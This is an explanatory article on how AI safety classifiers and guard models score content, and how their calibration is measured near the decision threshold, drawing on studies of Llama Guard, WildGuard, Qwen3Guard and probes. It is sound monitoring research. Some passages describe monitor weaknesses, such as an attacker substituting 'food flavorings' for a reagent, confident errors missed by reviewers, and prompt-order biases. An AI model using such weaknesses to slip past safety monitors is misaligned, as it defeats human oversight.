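# Calibration of AI safety classifiers near the decision threshold

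## How a safety classifier reaches a decision

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a message to an AI system, or the system's reply, breaks a safety policy. Developers run classifiers alongside their chatbots because teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does not stop every attempt at misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this reason for adding monitors to Google's Gemini models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Most classifiers return a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the content is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags content that scores above it, which usually means blocking it or passing it to a second check. Everything else goes through. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the content really is harmful. It matters most near the threshold, where a small change in the score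 would reverse the decision.

### The policy and the input

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's guard model of that name. A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks, "How do you buy a tiger in America?" The model's input begins with an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, followed by a written policy, the conversation and a description of the expected output. The policy is a numbered list of categories, such as violence and hate or criminal planning, and it describes in plain language what is and is not acceptable in each.

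An operator can replace this text with another policy. To make the model use the list of categories it is given, Inan and colleagues altered some training examples by deleting the category that the content violated and changing the label from "unsafe" to "safe". "Harmful" therefore means harmful under a particular policy, and the same sentence can correctly be labeled safe under one operator's policy and unsafe under another's.

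Many classifiers learn a policy only through labeled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples according to a policy and the classifier infers the boundary from the labels. Changing the policy then requires retraining the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as an input and reason from it to a verdict, so the policy is easy to revise. OpenAI concedes, however, that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

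The correct verdict on the tiger question is "safe", but if the assistant replies "Go to the zoo, steal one", the correct verdict on the reply is "unsafe", in the criminal planning category. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, where the classifier estimates the probability of a label given the prompt, from response classification, where it estimates that probability given both the prompt and the response. In practice, the prompt can affect the verdict on the response even when the response is blank. When Liu and colleagues replaced every response with a single blank space, which can hardly be harmful, three versions of Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% to 63% after harmless prompts and 16% to 29% after harmful ones.

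The prompt can carry information that the response lacks. For example, an attacker can tell a model to write "food flavorings" wherever it means a chemical reagent, so that the response looks harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt first and then, as the response is generated, assesses it in light of the prompt.

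### From logits to a score

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a number called a logit for every entry in its vocabulary. *SEALGuard* (2025), a guard model for Southeast Asian languages, computes 152,064 logits each time. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

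Llama Guard's two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", are single tokens, so the first token of its output already carries the verdict. To get a score, Liu and colleagues keep the logits of the label tokens, ignore the rest of the vocabulary and apply the softmax to what remains. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe":

score = e^u / (e^u + e^s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − s))

The score depends only on the difference between the logits. If the reply about the zoo gets a logit of 7 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe", the difference is 4 and the score is 1/(1 + e^−4), or about 0.98. Logits of 2 and −2 would give the same score.

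| Logit of "unsafe" minus logit of "safe" | Score |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.998 |

A given change in the logit difference moves the score less when the score is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. Increasing the difference by 2 raises the score by 0.38 if the difference starts at 0, but by less than 0.02 if it starts at 4.

A score computed from only the "safe" and "unsafe" probabilities can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to output either label. For example, a model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 6%, "safe" 2% and unrelated tokens the remaining 92% ends up with a score of 0.75. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), which scores images and text with the same two-label formula, keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control.

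Confidence differs from the score because it is the probability of whichever label the classifier chose. A harmless greeting with a score of 0.02 and the zoo reply with a score of 0.98 therefore both have a confidence of 0.98.

Some guard models return only a word. SEALGuard takes the most probable first token as its decision, which implicitly sets a threshold of 0.5 on the two-label score whenever one of the labels is the most probable token. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *OpenGuardrails* that Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, cannot have an adjustable threshold because it writes its verdict as a line of structured text. That seems too strong, since *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a rival guard model, measures how reliable Qwen3Guard's confidence is, so a usable probability must be recoverable from the model.

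### Guard models, probes and prompted models

Developers build guard models by training an existing language model further on labelled examples. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of their 13,997 annotated examples for training; the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports more than 1.19 million examples. Some newer guard models write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. Others, such as ResponseGuard in Na's *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), drop text generation and attach a small scoring layer to the network. Na measured 68 milliseconds per verdict for ResponseGuard and about ten seconds for a reasoning guard.

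A probe is much smaller than a guard model. Its input is the protected model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers that the model computes as it processes a conversation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x). The guard model uses the same function, but with the logit difference in place of the weighted sum. A probe needs very little extra computation because the protected model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

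The third option is to give a general-purpose language model a moderation prompt. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked such models to choose between (A), flag the content, and (B), do not flag it, and computed the score from the logits of the two letters. This works only where the provider exposes the logits. For OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, Hu had to use the verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10 written by the model. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini models and extracted a yes-or-no decision from the reply, which leaves no threshold to adjust.

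### The threshold and the two kinds of error

Operators choose thresholds in different ways. Wang and Li let an administrator set one for each request, with presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a classifier for prompts in Bangla, uses a threshold of 0.43, chosen on a development set of 348 examples, and offers 0.35 for deployments that need to catch more harmful prompts. A prompt that scores 0.40 is therefore refused at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. *PGuard* (2026) uses different thresholds for queries and responses. Cunningham and colleagues first decide what share of ordinary traffic they are willing to refuse, then set the threshold that produces it.

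A classifier can err by flagging harmless content (a false alarm) or by letting harmful content through (a miss). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, so neither can be calculated from overall accuracy. On Hu's test set, which has about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items from seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless content and missed 8% of the harmful content. OLMo-2-7B had a false-alarm rate of 10% but missed 54% of the harmful content.

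Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose five harmless requests score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.65, and five harmful ones score 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 gives one false alarm and one miss. Lowering it to 0.3 gives two false alarms and no misses, while raising it to 0.7 gives no false alarms and two misses. No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because one harmless request scores higher than two of the harmful ones.

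Allowing a detector slightly more false alarms can let it catch a much larger share of the cases it is looking for. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) measured this trade-off in detectors for unsafe content and for fabricated statements. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the negative cases, it caught an average of between 24% and 36% of the unsafe or fabricated ones, depending on the set-up. When it was allowed to wrongly flag 3%, it caught between 45% and 54%.

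Schwarz (2026) found limits to this adjustment in *The Entanglement Wall*. He fitted probes on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests and set each threshold so that about 95% of a separate harmful sample scored above it. He then applied the probes, unchanged, to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Across five models, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Choosing new thresholds on the matched pairs helped, but the average of the two error rates stayed between 23% and 33% because the scores of the two groups overlapped and no threshold could fully separate them.

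Moving the threshold sometimes has little effect. In Na's tests, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those values changed almost nothing.

Because a response appears a few words at a time, the classifier may score it repeatedly. ResponseGuard runs again after every sentence and stops the answer the first time the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. A harmless answer can reach the threshold after any sentence, so a threshold that suits finished answers may be too low for repeated scoring. Cunningham and colleagues guard against a related problem in their probes by averaging over neighbouring tokens, so that one stray high value does not block a whole response.

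### Two senses of "near the edge"

A case can be close in two ways, and confusing them causes much of the difficulty in this subject. The content may be close to the policy's line, so that careful people who know the policy would hesitate or disagree. Such content is borderline whatever score it gets. Or the classifier's score may be close to the threshold, which can happen even when the content is easy to judge.

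During an authorised investigation, a security analyst might ask how a captured piece of malicious software spreads. Schwarz uses this kind of work to show that legitimate analysis shares its vocabulary with an attack, while the authorisation that separates them may not appear in the text. The request is borderline, but if its technical vocabulary pushes the "unsafe" logit 4.6 above the "safe" one, the score is 0.99. That is as far from a threshold of 0.5 as the score for an open request for help with a crime.

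A classifier can also give a score near the threshold to an input that isn't a borderline case. When Liu and colleagues gave guard models the one-word prompt "unsafe", Llama-Guard3 put the probability of "safe" at 53.1%, which is a score of 0.47, just below a threshold of 0.5. Aegis-Guard-Permissive produced the same figure for a single space, which clearly doesn't violate a safety policy.

The Qwen team tried to capture the first sense directly. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application, and the operator can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). But the training labels came from models. The team trained classifiers on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and marked an item as controversial when their outputs conflicted. The label therefore covers partly content near the policy's line and partly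 content on which those particular classifiers happened to be unstable.

The difference determines which mistakes an operator can find. Sending cases with middling scores to a human reviewer catches errors only to the extent that they fall in that range, and they may not. *Safety Reconstructed* measures the rate of wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, and finds it substantially higher for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers in its comparison, than for the paper's own model. The analyst's request, which scored 0.99, would be blocked at a threshold of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.95, and a reviewer who receives only cases scored between 0.3 and 0.7 would never see it.

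## Measuring reliability near the threshold

A classifier's scores are calibrated if, among all the items with a given score, the share that is harmful equals the score. Of 100 items scored 0.7, about 70 should be harmful. With S for the score and Y = 1 for harmful content:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses this definition for tasks with two labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses confidence instead of the score, so that 80% of decisions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Liu and colleagues apply this second definition to guard models.

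A classifier's confidence can be calibrated even when its scores are not. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores half of a test set at 0.8 and the other half at 0.2, and that 70% of the first half and 10% of the second half are harmful. Every score is 0.10 too high. The classifier is right 70% of the time when it flags and 90% of the time when it doesn't, so its overall accuracy is 80%. This matches its confidence in its decisions, which is always 0.8, so that confidence is perfectly calibrated.

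### Calibration is not accuracy

A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 45% of the items it flags at a score of 0.55, because 45% of the items with that score are harmless. Frequent errors near the threshold alone therefore do not show miscalibration. Miscalibration is a gap between the score and the actual frequency of harmful items among those with that score, and a miscalibrated classifier can make fewer errors near the threshold than a calibrated one. If 90% of the items scored 0.55 were harmful, the classifier would be wrong on only 10% of those flags, but its score would be too low by 0.35.

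A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies dogs and cats in a set with equal numbers of each. If it outputs 0.5 every time, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart. A safety classifier could do the same on a test set where half the examples are harmful.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), so lower is better. It penalises a classifier that always answers 0.5, which gets 0.25, while a calibrated classifier that scores half the items at 0.9 and half at 0.1 gets 0.09. Log loss, another common measure, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily. For a harmful item, lowering the score from 0.4 to 0.01 raises the squared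 error from 0.36 to 0.98, but the log loss from 0.92 to 4.6. Both measures mix calibration with the ability to tell harmful from harmless content, so a poor result could come from a problem with either.

### Expected calibration error

Scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so few items in a test set share exactly the same one. Researchers therefore sort items into bins, such as all those with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and bins below it are overconfident. For decisions between two labels, the diagram usually begins at 0.5, because the more probable label always has at least that probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many items each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence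 may come from five items or five thousand. They print a histogram of the confidences above their diagrams.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of correct decisions in the bin and conf_b is the average confidence. To check the scores themselves, one replaces acc_b with the share of harmful items and conf_b with the average score.

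The weighting can hide a large error at the threshold. Take 1,000 items, most of them plainly harmless:

| Score | Items | Share harmful | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900 | 2% | 0 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.5, all of the classifier's flags come from the second row, and 70 of the 100 are false alarms. If the scores of 0.60 were calibrated, there would be 40. Yet the ECE is only 0.03, and Liu and colleagues treat only values above 0.10 as poor. A classifier whose scores were all wrong by 0.03 would have the same ECE, but hardly any of its decisions would be affected.

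*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a similar problem in models with many classes, where most of the probabilities are tiny and can dominate the calibration measure, hiding errors in the larger ones. It considers leaving out all values below a cut-off. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be to measure calibration error only for scores close to the threshold.

Maximum calibration error, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, is the largest gap in any bin. In the example it is 0.30, which reveals the problem. However, the largest gap may be far from the threshold, or may have arisen by chance in a bin with very few items.

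ECE also hides the direction of the error, because it uses absolute values. *V-ECE* (2026) splits calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. A classifier is overconfident where the label it favours is less likely than its score implies. In the example, the whole 0.03 is overconfidence. This split still doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, which an operator needs to know. A score of 0.9 for content that is harmful 70% of the time and a score of 0.1 for content that is harmful 30% of the time are both overconfident, but the first leads to more false alarms than the scores suggest and the second to more misses. The average score minus the share of harmful items separates the two cases, because it is positive in the first and negative in the second.

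### Wide bins and small samples

Errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin covers scores from 0.5 to 0.6 and holds equal numbers of items scored 0.52, of which 75% are harmful, and 0.58, of which 35% are harmful. The average score is 0.55 and 55% of the items are harmful, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. But both scores are off by 0.23, and the higher-scored items are less likely to be harmful. Kumar and colleagues proved that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. In an experiment with an image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed the true error was at least twice that.

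A bin can also include scores on both sides of the threshold. BanglaVeilGuard's threshold is 0.43, so a bin from 0.4 to 0.5 would mix prompts that the system refuses with prompts that it lets through.

Narrower bins reduce both problems but hold fewer items. If half of all items with a given score are harmful, the harmful share in a random sample of 20 will typically differ from one half by about 0.11. These chance deviations do not cancel in the ECE, because it averages absolute gaps. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 20 such items in every bin would have a measured ECE of about 0.09. With 400 items in a bin, the harmful share would be within about 0.05 of the true value 95% of the time.

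Sorting the items into bins of equal size makes the noise similar across bins, but most bins then cover the scores where most items fall. In the 1,000-item example, nine of ten equal bins would hold items scored 0.02. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from weather forecasting that corrects for part of the upward bias and needs fewer samples, though it can't make up for missing data on scores that rarely occur in the test set.

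*Just Ask Jev*, a 2026 study by Guo, Deng and colleagues, shows how much sampling noise can inflate measured calibration error. It tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, as a detector of failures such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. On the median benchmark, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.168. A perfectly calibrated model would have shown 0.074 from sampling noise alone, so chance could explain a good part of the measured error, but not all of it. On 24 of 31 benchmarks, the ECE was above the 95th percentile of what noise alone would produce.

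When the researchers pooled the benchmarks, Jev's ECE fell to 0.047. Pooling reduces noise, but it also lets scores that are too high on one benchmark offset scores that are too low on another. This affects Hu's main measure, pooled ECE, which Hu uses because estimates from about 200 items per benchmark are biased upward. Hu also gives a confidence interval for each figure by randomly redrawing the test items 2,000 times. The intervals account for sampling noise, but not for the possibility that errors on different benchmarks have cancelled out.

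To measure calibration near one threshold, an operator can draw a random sample of real traffic with scores in a narrow range around it, have people label the sample, and compare the share of harmful items with the average score. A few hundred labels in that range give a better estimate than thousands spread over all scores, as long as reviewers can agree on the labels.

### Errors by class and confident errors

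Class-conditional ECE splits the test set by true label and computes the error separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of harmless content, Hu found an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the opposite pattern, with 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. Its pooled ECE was the lowest of the five models Hu ranked, although it missed the most harmful content.

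Despite its name, this measure can show large gaps for a perfectly calibrated classifier. If a test set is 60% harmful and a classifier scores every item 0.6, the classifier is perfectly calibrated, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flags everything. Its confidence is always 0.6, but its accuracy is 100% on the harmful items, a gap of 0.4, and zero on the harmless items, a gap of 0.6. The class-conditional figures largely reflect the kind of error a classifier makes, which the false-alarm and miss rates show more plainly. An operator also can't use these figures to interpret the score of a new request, because its true label is unknown.

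The rate of confident errors used in *Safety Reconstructed* is easier to interpret. It is the share of all test items that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. But even a well-calibrated classifier makes some of these errors, and any classifier can avoid them by never reporting more than 90% confidence. In the 1,000-item example, the measure would count the 18 harmful items that scored 0.02, which is the number expected at that score. It would leave out the 70 false alarms at 0.60, where the scores are miscalibrated.

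### Recall at a low false-alarm rate

Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier catches. *Reasoning's Razor* measures it at a fixed false-alarm rate by raising the threshold until the classifier flags at most 1% of harmless items, then counting the harmful ones it still catches. This shows how the classifier performs at a threshold many operators would use.

A classifier's recall at a low false-alarm rate can differ sharply from its overall accuracy. At a threshold of 0.5, a Llama model that researchers had trained to reason before its verdict caught 76.9% of harmful content but also flagged 15.3% of harmless content. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless content, it caught only 13.8% of harmful content. Without reasoning, recall at the same limit was 40.0%. According to the researchers, the difference arises because reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so mistakes look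 as certain as correct verdicts. In one case, the score of a harmless prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as a model reasoned about it.

No threshold can separate items that have the same score. If 2% of harmless items score exactly 1, the highest possible score, any threshold that catches a harmful item also flags at least 2% of the harmless ones, so recall is zero when the false positive rate is limited to 1%. Such ties probably explain why the reasoning model's recall fell to zero at this limit on two of nine benchmarks, where it had caught 89% and 97% of harmful items at a threshold of 0.5. Na's reasoning guard, which gave nearly all items a score of 0 or 1, kept only about a tenth of its recall at the 1% limit.

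This measure depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so it cannot show whether a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance that an item is harmful. It is also unreliable on small test sets. With 100 harmless items, a 1% limit allows one false alarm, and the second-highest score among them sets the threshold, so a single mislabelled item can change the result considerably.

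### Coverage and selective risk

If a system can pass difficult cases to a person, what matters is how often it errs on the cases it keeps. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, sets out the standard definitions. A selection function g gives each input x a number that rises with uncertainty. The classifier decides the case if g(x) is no higher than a limit τ, and abstains otherwise. Then:

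coverage = P(g(X) ≤ τ)

selective risk = P(the decision is wrong | g(X) ≤ τ)

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among the remaining test items changes as items are removed, starting with the least confident. The curve falls as coverage shrinks if confidence is a good guide to errors, whereas removing items at random would leave it flat on average. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better.

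When Na's ResponseGuard abstained on the less confident half of its cases, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%, down from 17.2% overall, so the error rate in the less confident half was about 29%. A reviewer given that half would see most of the mistakes but would also have to check many correct verdicts.

A low ECE does not guarantee a good curve. In Hu's tests, OLMo-2-7B had a lower ECE than Gemma-2-9B (0.127 against 0.168). At half coverage, however, OLMo made errors on 24.7% of the cases it kept, and Gemma on 8.4%. Correcting the scores does not improve the curve if the correction preserves their ranking, because the same cases are still removed in the same order. Rabanser proves that such a correction cannot repair errors in the ranking.

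The usual curve counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and it leaves out the cost of review and the reviewers' mistakes. It also tends to define uncertainty as closeness to 0.5, so if an operator's threshold is 0.9, the first cases removed are those near 0.5 rather than those near the threshold.

### How base rates change the meaning of a score

The base rate is the share of all content that is harmful. It is often about half in test sets, but harmful requests may be rare in ordinary traffic. A score calibrated on such a test set can therefore be far too high for ordinary traffic.

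Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the items are harmful. It gives a score of 0.9 to 9% of the harmful items and 1% of the harmless ones, so 90% of the items with that score are harmful. Suppose it then scores a million requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. At the same rates, 90 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones score 0.9, so only 90 of the 10,080 requests with that score, or about 0.9%, are harmful.

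Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If s is a score calibrated on a half-harmful set and π is the new base rate, the probability that an item with that score is harmful is:

P(harmful | s) = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

| Score calibrated at a base rate of 50% | Meaning at 10% | Meaning at 1% | Meaning at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
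| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

At a base rate of one in 1,000, a request needs a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful. The lower base rate subtracts about 6.9 from the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits.

Some classifiers' scores depend on an explicit assumption about the base rate. The guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* compares how well a text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe", then converts the comparison into a score as if the two labels were equally common. The researchers test it at a threshold of 0.5 and note that the real proportion of unsafe texts is often unknown.

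The calculation assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look the same in traffic as in the test set, which may not be true. Test sets often include harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones, whereas much ordinary traffic is easy to recognise as harmless. If only 0.01% of harmless requests scored 0.9, instead of 1%, there would be about 100 harmless requests with that score and 90 harmful ones, so about 47% of requests scoring 0.9 would be harmful.

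Jev's results suggest that correcting for the base rate alone may not be enough. Jev ranked cases well, but its average probability differed from the share of positive cases by 0.125 on the median benchmark. A standard method that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores should have helped if the base rate were the only thing that had changed. Instead, it lowered F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690.

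Under the same assumption, the base rate does not affect false-alarm and miss rates, but it does affect the share of flags that are correct. If a classifier flags 40% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, about 98% of its flags would be correct on a half-harmful test set, but only about 4% would be correct on traffic with one harmful request in 1,000. ECE can also be misleading here, since a classifier that scored every request 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated on this traffic but would catch no harmful requests.

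Base rates can also change which classifier is preferable. Hu compares them by a cost:

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. When λ = 1 and at most 5% of content is harmful, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error. It misses 54% of harmful content but has a false-alarm rate of 10%, while Qwen2.5-32B misses only 9% but has a false-alarm rate of 19%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, λ would have to be about 190 for Qwen to be the better of the two.

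## How well guard models' confidence matches their accuracy

Most guard models tested on standard benchmarks are overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy varies so much between datasets that the same model can look well calibrated on one and badly on another.

### An early comparison of nine guards

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues ran nine guard models on twelve public datasets. They compared only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe", because the guards categorize harmful content differently. Among the six guards that can judge prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 0.144, compared with 0.161 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.285 for the original Llama Guard. MD-Judge, which judges only responses, had the lowest average on responses, at 0.114. Both of these lowest averages exceed 0.10, the level above which the researchers call calibration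 poor.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 0.063 on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark but 0.338 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The original Llama Guard showed the reverse, with 0.681 on the HarmBench requests and 0.090 on OpenAI's data. The mix of harmful and harmless content in each dataset probably explains much of this. When every item is harmful, every error is a miss, so a guard that seldom flags anything does badly, even if it gives few false alarms on other data.

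WildGuard and the two Llama Guard versions whose scores the researchers plotted classified most of the test prompts released with WildGuard with more than 90% confidence. Few of their scores therefore fell between 0.1 and 0.9, where an operator would look for doubtful cases. Jailbreaks were a harder test, and WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) on them was 0.349.

To find the source of the miscalibration, Liu and colleagues gave the six guards two nearly empty prompts: a single space and the word "unsafe". Neither contains a request, so both should score close to 0.

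| Guard | Score for a space | Score for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.245 | 0.818 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.011 | 0.165 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.469 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.706 | 0.905 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.469 | 0.835 |
| WildGuard | 0.005 | 0.080 |

At a threshold of 0.5, Aegis-Guard-Defensive flags a blank message, and three of the six guards flag the lone word. The first column shows each guard's bias towards "unsafe" when the message has no content, and the second shows how much one alarming word adds. For Llama Guard 3, the word raises the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits by about 2.1. If it had the same effect in a longer prompt, it would raise a score from 0.50 to 0.89.

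Newer guards are also influenced by text they should not be judging. *Safety Reconstructed* paired the same 250 safe responses first with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones, and had each guard classify the response. The verdict should not change, but the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. The share hardly changed for Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses.

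### General-purpose models and guards on the same items

Hu built the Safety-Flag benchmark to compare dedicated guards with general-purpose models given only a moderation prompt. It contains about 1,400 items, 198 to 200 from each of seven existing benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The items range from jailbreak prompts to everyday moral judgments and statements about minority groups. Hu ranked six general-purpose models and four guards, and also tested three reference models without ranking them.

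Each item keeps the label from its original benchmark, converted to "flag" or "do not flag". To check the conversion, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items without seeing the labels. Their agreement with the benchmark, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 and 0.87. But the conversion removes some borderline content. ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about groups of people, includes human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5, and Hu dropped the items rated 3. The models may therefore perform worse on content near the policy's line than they did in this test.

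The general-purpose models made very different kinds of errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Llama's very high ECE on harmless items, described earlier, comes from flagging almost everything with confidence.

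All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with pooled expected calibration error (ECE) ranging from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama. OLMo's pooled ECE of 0.127 is misleadingly low. Its ECE was 0.039 on the Aegis benchmark but 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful content, and it averaged 0.172 over the seven benchmarks. For the other models, the average and pooled ECE differ by 0.005 or less, which suggests that errors in opposite directions cancelled when Hu pooled OLMo's results.

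Hu left the moral judgments out of the comparison with dedicated guards, because content-safety guards are not meant to make them. On the other six benchmarks, the results were:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
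| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |

All four guards gave fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model and had a lower ECE. But their advantage in calibration is smaller than it looks. Llama-3.1-8B raises the general-purpose average considerably. Without it, the average ECE would be about 0.17, and ShieldGemma would be no better. The training data of the two best guards, WildGuard and Aegis, also overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. Where Hu found no such overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13.

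The guards missed harmful items at different rates partly because their policies differ. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so the model missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. Some of those verdicts may be correct under ShieldGemma's policy but count as confident errors because the benchmark applies a different one. An operator whose policy differs from the guard's would face the same problem.

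### The effect of the prompt and of written confidence

In Hu's standard prompt, a model answers (A) to flag an item and (B) to let it through. Exchanging the two letters changed some results dramatically:

| Model and benchmark | Original: false alarms / misses | Letters exchanged: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Ethics | 100% / 0% | 42% / 17% |
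| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% |

XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones, and Ethics contains the moral judgments. On these items, Llama and Gemma appear to favour (A) whatever it means, while OLMo favours (B) on Ethics. A preference for one letter therefore explains part of the contrast between Llama and OLMo, but not all of it, because Llama still gave more false alarms than misses on all three benchmarks where Hu swapped the meanings of (A) and (B).

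Rewording the instruction had less effect on the balance of errors. The more common kind of error stayed the same in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The error rates could still change substantially, as when Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%. Changing the moderation prompt is therefore likely to change the error rates at an existing threshold.

Hu also asked the models to write down their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six general-purpose models, this rating was better calibrated than the confidence computed from the logits. Llama's ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.189 and OLMo's from 0.127 to 0.040. But the written ratings were worse at separating correct verdicts from mistakes, again for all six.

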